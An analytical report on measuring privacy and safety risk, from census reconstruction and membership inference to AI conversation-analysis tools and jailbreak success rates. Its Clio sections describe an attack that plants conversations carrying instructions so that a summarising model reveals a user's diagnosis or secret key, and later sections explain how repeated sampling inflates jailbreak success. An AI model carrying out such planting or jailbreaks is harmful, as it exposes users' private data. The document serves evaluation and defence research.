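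The answer can change even if the type of data stays the same. The ICO describes a public authority that publishes statistics about the participants in a programme for three years but refuses to in the fourth. By then the programme had fewer participants, a high-profile event had given people a reason to identify them, and press reports had made more information about it public.

### Expert determination in US health privacy law

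US health privacy law gives hospitals and insurers two ways to turn patient records into data they can share freely. One is the Safe Harbor method, a checklist that requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, full birth dates and most of the ZIP code. The first three digits of a ZIP code can stay only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The hospital or insurer must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what remains.

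The other method, expert determination, depends on a judgement about an adversary. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains that someone with suitable statistical experience must determine that the risk of identification is "very small". The expert considers what an "anticipated recipient" could do with the data and any other reasonably available information, and documents the analysis. An expert might therefore approve detailed records for a locked research facility but not for a public website.

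HHS sets no numerical limit on the risk, as the law firm Hunton notes in *HHS Publishes Guidance on How to De-Identify Protected Health Information*. This makes the method flexible but makes "very small" hard to compare between datasets. For 100,000 patients, an average risk of 0.01% means an attacker could identify about ten people, while 1% means about 1,000. The wording also does not specify whether the expert should average the risk over all patients or use the risk for the patient who is easiest to identify. Some experts put a time limit on their approval because the risk can change, according to the Network for Public Health Law (2020).

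### Small and large epsilons

Supporters of testing against a limited adversary argue that worst-case definitions often require giving up too much or guarantee too little. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, make this case against differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. They note that the definition's inventors consider it safe when ε, the parameter that sets this limit, is at most 1.

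A small ε works well for counts but badly for individual records. Suppose a hospital wants to publish each patient's age, which could be anything from 0 to 100. One person can change the published value by up to 100, so the standard method adds noise that averages 100/ε years. At ε = 1 the average error is 100 years, which makes the ages useless. Reducing it to two years would require an ε of 50. The odds that a suspicion about a patient is true could then rise by a factor of about 5 followed by 21 zeros, which is no protection in practice.

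Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez report that many real deployments of differential privacy have used very large values of ε, some above 50, and that few of the organisations involved tested how much privacy remained. They conclude that anyone who uses differential privacy has to test the result against attacks, which removes its main advantage over older methods. This argument is strong for large ε, but they go too far in extending it to every ε above zero. At ε = 1, an attacker's 10% suspicion can rise to at most 23%, whatever the attacker knows, and nobody has to run an attack to establish that limit.

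They also object that differential privacy adds noise for people who don't need it. A patient with very common characteristics gets as much noise as one with a rare combination. The definition also hides whether someone is in the data, which is pointless for a national census, which is supposed to include everyone.

They prefer a revised k-anonymity, which requires that an intruder who knows the release, the method and any outside dataset has at most a 1/k chance of linking a record to the right person. This would rule out the kind of software Cohen attacked, which they say publishers very rarely use. But because the intruder may have any outside dataset, this is still a worst-case definition, though of a narrower harm. They also concede that k-anonymity fails when two releases overlap.

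Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, replies that choosing ε is hard because judging privacy risk is hard, and that any serious method has the same difficulty. A publisher has no formula for choosing between k = 5 and k = 50 either. Cyffers doesn't dispute that differential privacy reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, the best ordinary models are about 90% accurate, while a fully private one with ε = 8 is 39.2% accurate.

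Part of the reply is that a large ε can mean different things. In the drug survey with two possible answers, people gave the true answer 75% of the time at ε = 1.1. If a survey asked for a favourite emoji out of 3,790, the same 75% would require an ε of about 9.3. At ε = 1.1, the emoji survey would return a wrong answer 99.92% of the time. Whether the larger value is acceptable depends on the secret. At ε = 9.3, an observer's chance of guessing the emoji would rise from one in 3,790 to three in four, which is a large gain in knowledge but probably harmless.

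The scope of a reported ε can matter more than its size. Cyffers recounts that Apple advertised an ε of 1 for its first deployment but allowed a total of 16 per day, which could add up to 48 after three days. The same algorithm can also have a different ε against a different adversary. When many people train a model together through a central server, the ε against outsiders is roughly the ε against the server divided by the square root of the number of people. With 10,000 participants, a company could report an ε of 0.1 if it assumes the server is honest, or 10 for the same system if it doesn't.

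The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that a very large ε offers little formal assurance, and Cyffers welcomes attack studies as a way to interpret it. They disagree mainly about who bears the burden of proof. Cyffers wants anyone who claims privacy without differential privacy to justify the claim, instead of leaving critics to break each new method. Organisations kept using k-anonymity and similarity tests for synthetic data after researchers had shown how to defeat them, which supports Cyffers's position.

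### The dispute over the 2020 US census

The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for its 2020 census after its own staff had attacked the 2010 results. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2024) reports that the change made the data less useful for analysis, delayed its release and led to two lawsuits. Hauer and Santos-Lozada argued that the noise would distort COVID-19 rates. These rates use population counts as denominators, and noise distorts small counts the most. If a village of 50 people is recorded as having 45, its rate will be 11% too high.

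Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez cite the bureau's published figures as an example of an ε above 50. So data users were complaining about too much noise in a release with a very weak formal guarantee. This is probably possible because the total ε is split among a huge number of statistics, and each gets only a small share.

Critics also questioned whether the attack justified the change. The bureau's staff had used the published tables to reconstruct a record for each person, including race and ethnicity. They matched these records to names using address, age and sex. In 2019 the bureau reported that 17% of the records were exact matches, assuming an attacker with publicly available data. Francis and Wagner argue that such a figure means little by itself. If an election result is 600 votes to 500, anyone can reconstruct all 1,100 ballots without learning how any one person voted.

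They prefer to report an attack's precision (the share of its guesses that are correct) together with its recall (roughly the share of people it reaches). With perfect information about names and addresses, the bureau's attack had a precision of 75% and a recall of 64%. Francis had shown that a much simpler method, guessing that everyone belonged to the most common racial and ethnic group on their census block, had the same precision and a recall of 98%. This method worked just as well on the new, differentially private data, because many blocks are fairly uniform and the bureau intends to publish their make-up.

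The bureau's researchers later agreed that correct guesses about people in a block's majority shouldn't count as privacy violations. They designed a new attack that reached 95% precision for one group of residents, each the only person of their sex and age band on their block. With public data, this group was 0.3% of the population, or about 908,000 people. Francis and Wagner accept that this is a real vulnerability but doubt that it is a meaningful risk. Deciding whether 0.3% is small enough to ignore involves the same question Dwork and Roth raised about exposing "just a few" people.

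The criticism doesn't apply to every attack on census data. Guessing based on the majority would have found none of the transgender children in the simulation Desfontaines described, because the guess would have been that nobody's recorded sex had changed.

### Residents missing from the Massachusetts voter list

Linkage attacks can also look more certain than they are. *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) re-examined the case that had helped shape the US health privacy rules. Sweeney had matched Weld's medical record to the only voter in Cambridge with his birth date, sex and ZIP code. But the voter list omitted many residents, so the record could have belonged to an unregistered man who shared all three details.

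An attacker needs to know that someone is unique in the whole population, and being unique on a list doesn't prove that. Barth-Jones calls the belief in a complete list "the myth of the perfect population register", as the privacy association IAPP reported in 2012. The Cambridge list had a mismeasured denominator because it counted voters, while the claim was about residents.

As a rough calculation, suppose the list left out 30,000 adults, spread evenly over the 365,000 possible combinations of birth date, sex and ZIP code. The chance that at least one of them shared a particular voter's combination would be about 8%. In a city with many students, the risk of error would be higher for young people. If the list left out 1,000 people born in a single year, the chance for a voter born that year would be about 24%. Most matches would still be correct under these assumptions, but an attacker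 couldn't tell from the list alone which ones were wrong.

### Base rates in attack studies

Studies of membership inference have a related problem. In these attacks, an attacker tries to work out whether a person's record was in a dataset, such as a model's training data. Membership can reveal sensitive information if, for instance, everyone in the dataset has the same disease. Researchers usually test the attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, although nearly everyone in a real population is a non-member.

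Francis and Wagner give the example of an attack that flags every member correctly but also wrongly flags 5% of non-members. Its precision depends on the base rate, which here is the share of people tested who really are members. For 2,000 people, the results would be:

| Members among the 2,000 | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (50%) | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |
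| 200 (10%) | 200 | 90 | 69% |
| 20 (1%) | 20 | 99 | 17% |

The attack is equally good at telling members from non-members in every row. But in the last row, five of every six people it flags aren't in the data. A researcher who reported 95% would have measured precision over a population that hardly any real attacker would face.

Francis and Wagner then apply this correction to published attacks on a model trained on the hospital records of 10,000 people in Texas. In the scenario that most favours the attacker, there are about 30 non-members for every member. They conclude that even the stronger of two attacks could reach 95% precision for only one target in 8,000.

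Francis and Wagner's own figures don't support this. They list the stronger attack as catching 10% of members while wrongly flagging 0.001% of non-members. Among 1,000 members and 30,000 non-members, it would flag 100 people correctly and, on average, 0.3 wrongly, which is a precision of 99.7% and exposes about one target in 310. In another scenario, where the attacker knows only that the records come from Texas, they put the state's population at 2.4 million, about a tenth of the true figure. With 24 million people, the attack's precision would be about 81%. The attack's listed rates are approximate, since Francis and Wagner read them off a graph. Even so, it looks far more dangerous than they suggest, because base rates, which can greatly weaken an attack with many false alarms, matter much less for one with very few.

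Other studies credit an attack with information the attacker already had. Xu and colleagues reported in 2017 that they could recover 73% to 91% of people's movements from anonymised counts of mobile phones. They also suggested that an attacker who knew someone's home and workplace could find that person's trace. Francis and Wagner point out that someone who spends ten hours a day at home and eight at work is in one of those two places 75% of the time. The attack might therefore have revealed almost nothing new, though Francis and Wagner couldn't obtain the data to check.

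Their remedy is to compare each attack with the best guesses that someone could make about people who aren't in the dataset. If P is the attack's precision and B is the precision of those guesses, the improvement is:

(P − B) / (1 − B)

An attack that raises precision from 50% to 75% scores 0.5, and so does one that raises it from 94% to 97%. An attack that is 95% accurate scores zero if guessing is also 95% accurate. The choice of baseline can change a study's conclusion. Fredrikson and colleagues used a model that recommends doses of the drug warfarin to predict patients' genetic markers. Their predictions were 22% more accurate than guesses based on published averages, but only 3% more accurate for patients in the training data than for other patients.

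Francis and Wagner also looked for malicious attacks on anonymised data, asking dozens of colleagues, including staff at data protection authorities and census bureaus, and found none. This is some evidence that ordinary protections deter most people, but weaker evidence about careful attackers, because someone who downloads a public dataset and analyses it at home leaves no trace.

### Bayes security

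Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues (2020), in *Bayes Security*, offer a formal compromise between average-case and worst-case metrics. Their attacker sees a system's output and tries to guess the secret behind it. They compare how often this attacker is wrong with how often the attacker would have been wrong without the output:

β = error rate after seeing the output / error rate before seeing it

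If β is 1, the output didn't help the attacker, and if it is 0, the attacker always guesses correctly. β depends on what the attacker believed beforehand, so Bayes security, written β*, is the lowest β across all possible starting beliefs. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues prove that β is always lowest when the attacker has already narrowed the secret down to two equally likely possibilities, the two that the system's outputs make easiest to tell apart. The attacker then guesses correctly with probability 1 − β*/2.

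The metric therefore covers the worst pair of secrets. But it averages over the system's possible outputs, whereas differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn from even the least likely output.

In the drug survey, an attacker who guesses from the answer is wrong 25% of the time, compared with 50% without it, so β* is 0.5. The table compares this with some other releases:

| Release | Most that the odds can change | β* | Attacker's success, starting from 50% |
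|---|---|---|---|
| One survey answer | 3 times | 0.5 | 75% |
| Two survey answers from the same person | 9 times | 0.5 | 75% |
| A survey with a million possible answers, at ε = 10 | 22,026 times | 0.978 | 51.1% |
| One complete record, chosen at random from a million | No limit | 0.999999 | 50.00005% |

The third row supports testing against a limited adversary. The survey looks unsafe if judged by ε alone, but it gives the true answer only about 2% of the time, so it rarely helps an attacker decide between two candidates.

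In the second row, two answers from the same person agree 62.5% of the time, and the attacker is then right 90% of the time. When the answers differ, the attacker learns nothing and has to guess. The overall success rate is still 75%, so β* shows no loss of privacy from asking again, even though the people whose answers agreed are more exposed. In the last row, the release scores almost perfectly even though it publishes somebody's complete medical record.

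Bayes security is practical for systems that can't be analyzed with proofs, because a tester can estimate β* by running the system many times. Testers can't reliably estimate ε this way, since the outputs that violate the limit may be too rare to appear. Bayes security also has a composition rule, under which the β* of two independent releases together is at least the product of their separate values. However, finding the worst pair of secrets can mean comparing every secret with every other. The metric also assumes an attacker who only observes outputs, so it doesn't cover someone who rewrites a prompt until a chatbot complies.

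### When the adversary is stronger than assumed

A limited-adversary test can accurately measure how well a defense handles the attacker it describes and still be badly wrong about the attacker the defense actually faces. MetaSecAlign, for example, stopped nearly every attack on a fixed benchmark but hardly any adaptive attacks.

Even a small chance of a stronger attacker can dominate the risk. Suppose a company finds that its assumed attacker succeeds 1% of the time. If there is a 5% chance that the real attacker is much more capable and succeeds 80% of the time, the overall risk is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 80%, or about 5%. Stopping the assumed attacker completely would reduce the total only to 4%. The company would gain more by checking the 5% estimate, which its test can't measure.

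The assumption can fail if the attacker uses information the test ignored. US Safe Harbor rules focus on details such as birth dates and ZIP codes, but Sweeney told Health Data Management that any unique combination of details found in both an anonymous and an identified dataset can identify someone. The motivated intruder test is broader because it covers whatever the intruder could plausibly find at the time.

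Cohen, Altman and colleagues argue in *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) that privacy rules should assume as little as possible about who will use the data. They would not let a publisher assume, for instance, that attackers know almost nothing about the people in the data, or rely on keeping its anonymisation method secret. They contrast the French regulator, which requires identification to be impossible in practice "by any means whatsoever", with the ICO's draft guidance, which let organisations consider how likely anyone was to try. But they accept that a rule with no assumptions would permit only releases that contain no information.

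The usual precaution is to repeat the test as conditions change. The ICO tells organisations to reassess the risk when researchers discover new attacks, when related datasets appear, or before new people get access. This works while the organisation controls access to the data or model. A research facility can close an account, and a company that runs its own chatbot can quickly add a safeguard. A published dataset or downloaded model cannot be recalled, so its protection has to hold against attackers who appear years later with tools that did not exist when the test took place.

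## Whether an outsider can fill the denominator

A minimum group size protects people only if the other members of the group are real. A hospital can be fairly confident that they are, because a stranger can't easily invent 49 patients, but an AI company that studies its users' conversations can't be, because anyone can open an account and start chatting. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses such a minimum in Clio, a research tool it renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Researchers have since shown how an outsider could reach the minimum with fake conversations.

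### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic built Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) to learn what people use Claude for without having staff read their chats. A small language model, told to leave out private information, reads each conversation and briefly answers a question about it, such as what the user asked for. Software then groups answers with similar meanings, and Clio drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. A larger model, also told to leave out private information, reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and short summary. Finally, a model rates each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio deletes those rated 1 or 2.

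The minimum size should ensure that a published summary describes something many people did, so that one user's secret doesn't appear in it. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes this protection as loosely based on k-anonymity. Tamkin and colleagues didn't claim a formal guarantee, which they thought would be difficult to apply to free-form text, and relied instead on several imperfect layers of protection. When they ran 5,000 real conversations through Clio, they found no private information in the final summaries.

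That check measured how often Clio leaks information from ordinary conversations. The paper's list of remaining privacy risks includes personal details that slip through every layer and harm to small communities, but not planted conversations. Yet the same paper shows that one operator can control many accounts. When Anthropic used Clio to look for abuse, it found a large group of conversations from many accounts, all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. After investigating, it concluded that the accounts were coordinated and banned them. Anthropic had switched off the minimum size for these searches so it could act against individual accounts. In a privacy study, Clio would have counted each of those accounts as a separate user.

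### One real user among fifty conversations

*Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker supplies almost the whole group. If Clio's minimum group size is 50, the attacker plants 49 conversations that resemble the one they want to expose. If the target's conversation joins them, the group reaches 50 and Clio publishes a summary, even though 49 of the conversations are padding. Otherwise, the group stays at 49 and Clio drops it. The planted conversations also contain instructions that push the summarising model to state the target's diagnosis.

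Annamalai and colleagues attacked their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. In each of 100 tests, they added one medical conversation, the target, to 1,000 real conversations from the public WildChat collection. A language model wrote each target from an invented patient's age, gender, symptoms and disease. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of 47 possible diseases. Given only that information, the language model that wrote the targets guessed the right disease 22% of the time.

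The results depended on which models ran Clio:

| Models running Clio | Target joined the planted group | Right disease, guessing when unsure | Targets answered, if allowed to decline | Share of those answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89% | 71% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 46% | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 52% | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 43% | 34% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from Qwen, but Anthropic runs Clio on Claude and wrote its instructions for Claude. With the Claude models, the attacker named the right disease for 34 of the 100 targets, only 12 more than by guessing alone. For 17 targets, the published summary revealed the disease and the attacker was right every time. For the other 83, the attacker had to guess and was right for 17. An attacker who declined to guess would have only the 17 reliable diagnoses that the summaries revealed.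 Guessing without Clio's output would have been right for only four of those 17 people.

Some of Clio's layers did help. The Claude model that wrote the first short answers left out the disease for 51 of the 100 targets, so the later layers couldn't reveal it. Those 51 cases pad the denominator in a test of the later layers, which exposed 17 of the other 49 targets, or 35%.

Annamalai and colleagues tested the auditor separately, on attacks where the attacker knew five symptoms. Across the four model families, the summaries exposed 163 targets. The auditor rated none of these summaries unacceptable and gave 94 the top score for privacy. If the summaries count as independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its detection rate is about 2%. Its justifications included statements that the summaries contained no names or locations and that age and gender are common information.

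The attack also worked outside medicine. It recovered the secret key for an online service from 56 of 100 invented requests for help building an app. These requests made the attack easier, because each included an instruction for the model to reproduce the key exactly.

### Whether to report 98% or 2%

Anthropic's studies use far more than 1,000 conversations, and in a larger collection the target's conversation could fall into more groups. Annamalai and colleagues repeated the test with larger samples and an attacker who knew five symptoms. With the Claude models, the share of targets for whom the attack gave an answer fell from 26% with 1,000 conversations to 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000, though all the answers in the largest test were correct.

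If that test also used 100 targets, 2% is two people, and two correct answers are weak evidence of perfect precision. An attacker without the summaries would have been right 53.2% of the time, according to the paper. At that rate, two guesses would both be right 28% of the time. (The 53.2% can't be an average over only two targets, so it probably covers more cases.) The smaller tests are better evidence. The attacker answers only when a published summary matches the planted conversations and names a disease. With 1,000 conversations and the Claude models, every such answer was right, 17 out of 17 in one test and 26 out of 26 in another.

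If Anthropic said that Clio protected 98% of the targets in the largest test, that would be accurate as a pass rate but misleading as a claim about privacy, because the attacker can tell which attempts worked. Someone who attacked 500 people separately would expect to learn about ten diagnoses, and the 490 failures would not make those ten less reliable. The 2% success rate should also be reported with the attack's precision. An attack that named a disease for every target and was right 2% of the time would have the same success rate, but nobody could learn anything from it.

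Neither figure is the risk to a typical Claude user. The 2% applies when a person's conversation is in the study and an attacker who knows five of their symptoms has targeted them with 49 planted conversations. Random sampling makes success much less likely. If Anthropic studied one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would have to plant about 49,000 to get 49 into the study. The target's own conversation would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included, however many the attacker planted.

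Planting extra conversations to be safe also makes the summarising model less likely to read the target's conversation. In the copy of Clio, the model read only 50 conversations from each group, so in a group with 1,000 planted conversations it would have about a 5% chance of reading the target's.

To tell users how likely they are to be exposed, a company can multiply these probabilities together and report the very small result. But a company that calls its tool privacy-preserving promises privacy to each user, including those somebody wants to expose. For that promise, 2% is the better figure to report, along with the precision and what the attacker knew.

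### Anthropic's pilot and outside audit

Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic before publishing. Anthropic commented on how feasible the attack was, acknowledged the general risk, and listed fixes it was exploring, such as better filtering and tighter limits on access to Clio.

Anthropic later gave outsiders more access to Clio's results. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group designed a study of about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers received summaries and counts but never the conversations, and Anthropic staff checked every summary before sharing it. Anthropic also published these results and hopes to expand the programme.

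Before publishing, Anthropic asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the results. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says that the lab had two weeks, $1,000 of Claude credits with an offer of more, and a written threat model based partly on the UK's motivated intruder test. The lab could not identify anyone, but it linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's summary repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. To prevent this, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially.

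The audit is good evidence about an intruder who only reads what Anthropic publishes. It could not test planting, because the auditors received finished summaries of conversations that Anthropic had already sampled. A higher minimum would not solve the problem of planting. Raising it from 50 to 500 would make the attacker plant ten times as many conversations, but the group could still contain only one real user.

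Anthropic considered planted conversations in its threat model and judged the attack possible but far too difficult for the reward. It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing the dates or the research question. The planted conversations would then have to survive random sampling, end up in the same group, and pass automated and human review.

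Part of this argument conflicts with Anthropic's statement elsewhere in the same document that it doesn't treat any part of its method or a study's configuration as secret. If attackers may know everything about a study, the defence can't depend on hiding its dates and questions, though it can still depend on random sampling, which works even if the attacker knows the sampling rate.

In their reply, Annamalai and colleagues focus on who might have this knowledge in advance. A researcher who helps design a study knows its questions and may know roughly when sampling will happen. That researcher, or an acquaintance, could plant conversations and later read the results. Anthropic's threat model covers an outsider who plants conversations and a malicious researcher who designs a misleading study, but not one person who combines the two roles. Anthropic already knew and trusted the three partner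 groups in the pilot, so this risk matters more for the planned expansion.

Annamalai and colleagues also argue that attackers can produce the necessary volume, citing Anthropic's own reports of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training other models, sending nearly 3 million requests a day at the peak. Anthropic doesn't say whether these requests were the kind of consumer chats that its studies sample, and it eventually detected and disrupted the campaign. The case shows that a well-funded attacker could plant tens of thousands of conversations, but not that the attacker could get a particular target's conversation into the sample.

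An attacker also needs to see the results. In March 2026, soon after the attack became public, Desfontaines's *Research highlight* suggested that Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, because Anthropic wasn't sharing the data publicly, probably had reasonable internal security, and analysed only a sample of conversations. Desfontaines still objected that Anthropic's privacy analysis didn't depend on any of these conditions and presented the design as safe in itself. By August, Anthropic had written down a threat model, as Desfontaines had urged, but it had also published detailed results, so the first condition no longer held. It is still reasonable to argue that a tool only a few employees can use doesn't need a formal guarantee.

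### Replacing the threshold with noise

Google's Urania does a similar job with differential privacy, adding random noise to each group's size before comparing it with the minimum. At the setting Liu and colleagues used for this step (ε = 1), one conversation can change the chance that a group passes by a factor of at most 2.7. An attacker who plants 49 conversations can therefore no longer be sure that the target's conversation was the fiftieth.

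Urania also changes how the summaries are written. For each sampled conversation, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and gives only the most common keywords to the model that writes the summary. That model never sees a conversation or a description of one, so instructions planted in a conversation can't make it repeat what a user said.

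Urania's differential privacy makes its results less detailed. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the version without differential privacy filed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues found that Urania recovered 72% of the ordinary version's topics at their weakest privacy setting and only 8% at their strictest. The epsilons for each step add up to about 17 at the weakest setting and 5 at the strictest. At ε = 17, the odds that a suspicion is true can rise by a factor of about 24 million, so the setting that recovered the most topics gave almost no formal privacy guarantee.

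Noise can still make an attack less reliable at such settings. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania whose keywords were the list of possible diseases, which favours the attacker. With the Claude models, the share of correct answers fell from 100% against Clio to 65% against Urania at ε = 50 and 48% at ε = 25. But with Qwen at ε = 50, every answer was correct. Kairouz worked on both Urania and the attack, so an independent comparison would be useful.

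Liu and colleagues had earlier run their own privacy test, without planted conversations, to check whether the summaries revealed the presence of one sensitive conversation among 100. Their attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against a simplified version of Clio, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. A company relying on that test could have concluded that the two systems were almost equally private.

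Google has since used Urania on a much larger scale. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini chatbot to create or edit images. It reports a total ε of at most 0.04, which means a 10% suspicion about a particular conversation could rise to at most 10.4%. The study still produced about 800 groups, with titles as specific as "Generating Met Gala Outfits and Red Carpet Looks".

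Random sampling probably helps to explain such a small ε. If a conversation has a probability q of entering the study, then the results don't depend on it at all with probability 1 − q. For an analysis that would have privacy parameter ε without sampling, the overall value is:

ε after sampling = ln(1 + q × (e^ε − 1))

With q at 2% and ε at 1, this comes to about 0.034. The formula holds only if the attacker doesn't know whether the target's conversation is in the sample, and Tucker-Ray and colleagues don't give their sampling rate. But the formula shows how a formal guarantee can include the privacy benefit of the same sampling that Anthropic relies on informally.

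Tucker-Ray and colleagues also dropped groups with fewer than 50 conversations as an extra precaution. Their guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so for someone with 100 conversations in the sample, the limit on ε would be 4, which allows the odds to change by a factor of 55. They don't report how many topics the noise hid, so we can't tell whether Urania has overcome its earlier loss of coverage. The study does show that differential privacy is practical for broad questions about millions of conversations. Noise is a bigger problem when a company is looking for rare kinds of misuse, because it hides small groups of conversations whether they come from patients or criminals.

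### Who can add to the count

An attacker can sometimes exploit a group-size rule without manipulating a language model. OpenAI's studies of how people use ChatGPT sort conversations into fixed categories and publish only results that cover at least 100 users. Annamalai and colleagues argue that planted conversations could also help meet this minimum, though they haven't tested this. In principle, an attacker who controlled 99 of the 100 users behind a result could subtract their own conversations from the published totals and learn the category of the remaining user's conversation.

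The general test for a rule like this is whether anyone with an interest in the result can add to the count. If not, the people counted toward the minimum are at least real, although k-anonymity's other weaknesses remain. If so, the publisher could make it harder to add records, for example by verifying each user's identity and limiting how many conversations one person contributes. Otherwise the publisher needs a guarantee, such as differential privacy, that still holds when the attacker has written every record except the target's.

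The same test applies to safety rates, where the developer may be the interested party. A company that chooses its own test prompts can add harmless ones, and a car company can add miles on quiet roads. Differential privacy doesn't help with this padding. Someone without a stake in the result has to choose the cases, or the company has to publish enough detail for others to remove the padding and recalculate the rate.

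## What repeated attempts and scoring errors do to a pass rate

Even a pass rate with an unpadded denominator can be a poor guide to how a model handles a persistent attacker. Many tests send each request once, but an attacker who is refused can ask again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails nine times may succeed on the tenth.

### One try and a hundred tries

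Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request with probability p each time, and the tries are independent. It behaves acceptably on one try with probability 1 − p, and on all of K tries with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance that it fails at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is about 10% after ten tries, 50% after 69, 63% after 100 and 98% after 392.

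But a 99% pass rate doesn't mean that p is 1% for every request. The table compares three imaginary models that all pass 99% of a test with one try per request:

| Model | Requests that fail on one try | Within 10 tries | Within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: every request fails 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| Mixed: one request in ten fails 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
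| Patchy: one request in 100 always fails, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

All other cases lie between the uniform and patchy models. If the average failure rate on one try is p, the share of requests that fail within K independent tries is at least p and at most 1 − (1 − p)^K. Repetition helps an attacker most when the failures are spread evenly over many requests, because more tries add little to the chance of failure on a request that already fails most of the time.

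The patchy model isn't necessarily safer. If its weak requests include one for a nerve agent, an attacker gets the recipe on the first try and can pass on a prompt that always works. A limit on attempts wouldn't help, though the developer could find the weak requests and fix them. The uniform model has no specific weak requests to fix, but limiting an attacker to ten tries instead of 100 would reduce the chance of success from 63% to about 10%.

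A tester can tell the uniform model from the patchy one only by sending each request many times. Repeated tries are uncorrelated in the uniform model and perfectly correlated in the patchy one, and that correlation is the key difference, as it is with reworded prompts.

The average is still the right measure for some attacks. A criminal who sends 10,000 different malicious emails to users of an AI assistant, and doesn't care which ones work, would expect about 100 successes against any of the three models. The distribution matters when an attacker has one goal and keeps trying.

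A claim about repeated attempts also needs far more evidence than a claim about one. Suppose the company with the email assistant wants to say that 1,000 emails have at most a 1% chance of making the assistant leak a file. If every email is equally likely to work, each can have at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a leak. By the rule of three, the company would need about 300,000 independent tests without a leak to support that. Even then, the result would cover only emails like the ones tested, and an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts.

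### Comparing one try with the best of 392

Researchers often compare attack success rates without giving the attackers equal numbers of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the term "attack success rate" is misleading, because the rate is usually the share of attack goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. A researcher can therefore raise it just by allowing more attacks per goal.

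Their main example is a study of Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, in which Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for a well-known attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG adds a string of characters to a harmful request and refines the string over 500 steps. After those steps, Huang and colleagues graded a single answer from the model.

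Generation Exploitation keeps the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues took eight answers from each of 49 combinations of settings, for a total of 392 answers per request. A scoring model selected the most promising answer, and a separate judge graded it. If each answer had a 1% chance of being harmful, 98% of requests would produce at least one harmful answer.

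Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. They suggest a fairer test would also grade 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produced along the way. That would equalise the number of answers but not the computing power, since GCG probably needs more for each string. Someone who can collect 392 answers may well succeed with Generation Exploitation, but neither the criticism nor the gap between 89% and 31% shows which method is better.

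### Repeating the request without a jailbreak

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable. They used the same 100 requests with the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat, and sampled 49 answers to each request under each of 49 combinations of settings.

When one answer was counted per request, about 20% of attacks succeeded under almost all settings. The rate changed noticeably only at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words). But the chance that at least one of 49 answers was harmful rose with temperature.

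The success rates for individual requests explain the difference. As the temperature rose, many requests became less likely to get a harmful answer, but more of the requests that had almost never worked gained a small chance of getting one. The average success rate stayed about the same, while the model became less like the patchy model and more like the uniform one. With an average of 20%, the share of requests that succeed at least once in 49 tries could be anywhere from 20% to more than 99.99%, depending on how the successes are spread across requests. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that Huang and colleagues' high rate came from combining random answers with many tries, not from settings that were weak in themselves.

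The same problem can make an elaborate jailbreak look more useful than it is. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, trying each method about 50 times per request but the plain request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests, compared with 31% in Chu and colleagues' single-try baseline. In Chu and colleagues' comparison, the best of the 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on that model, and many of the others scored less than 60%.

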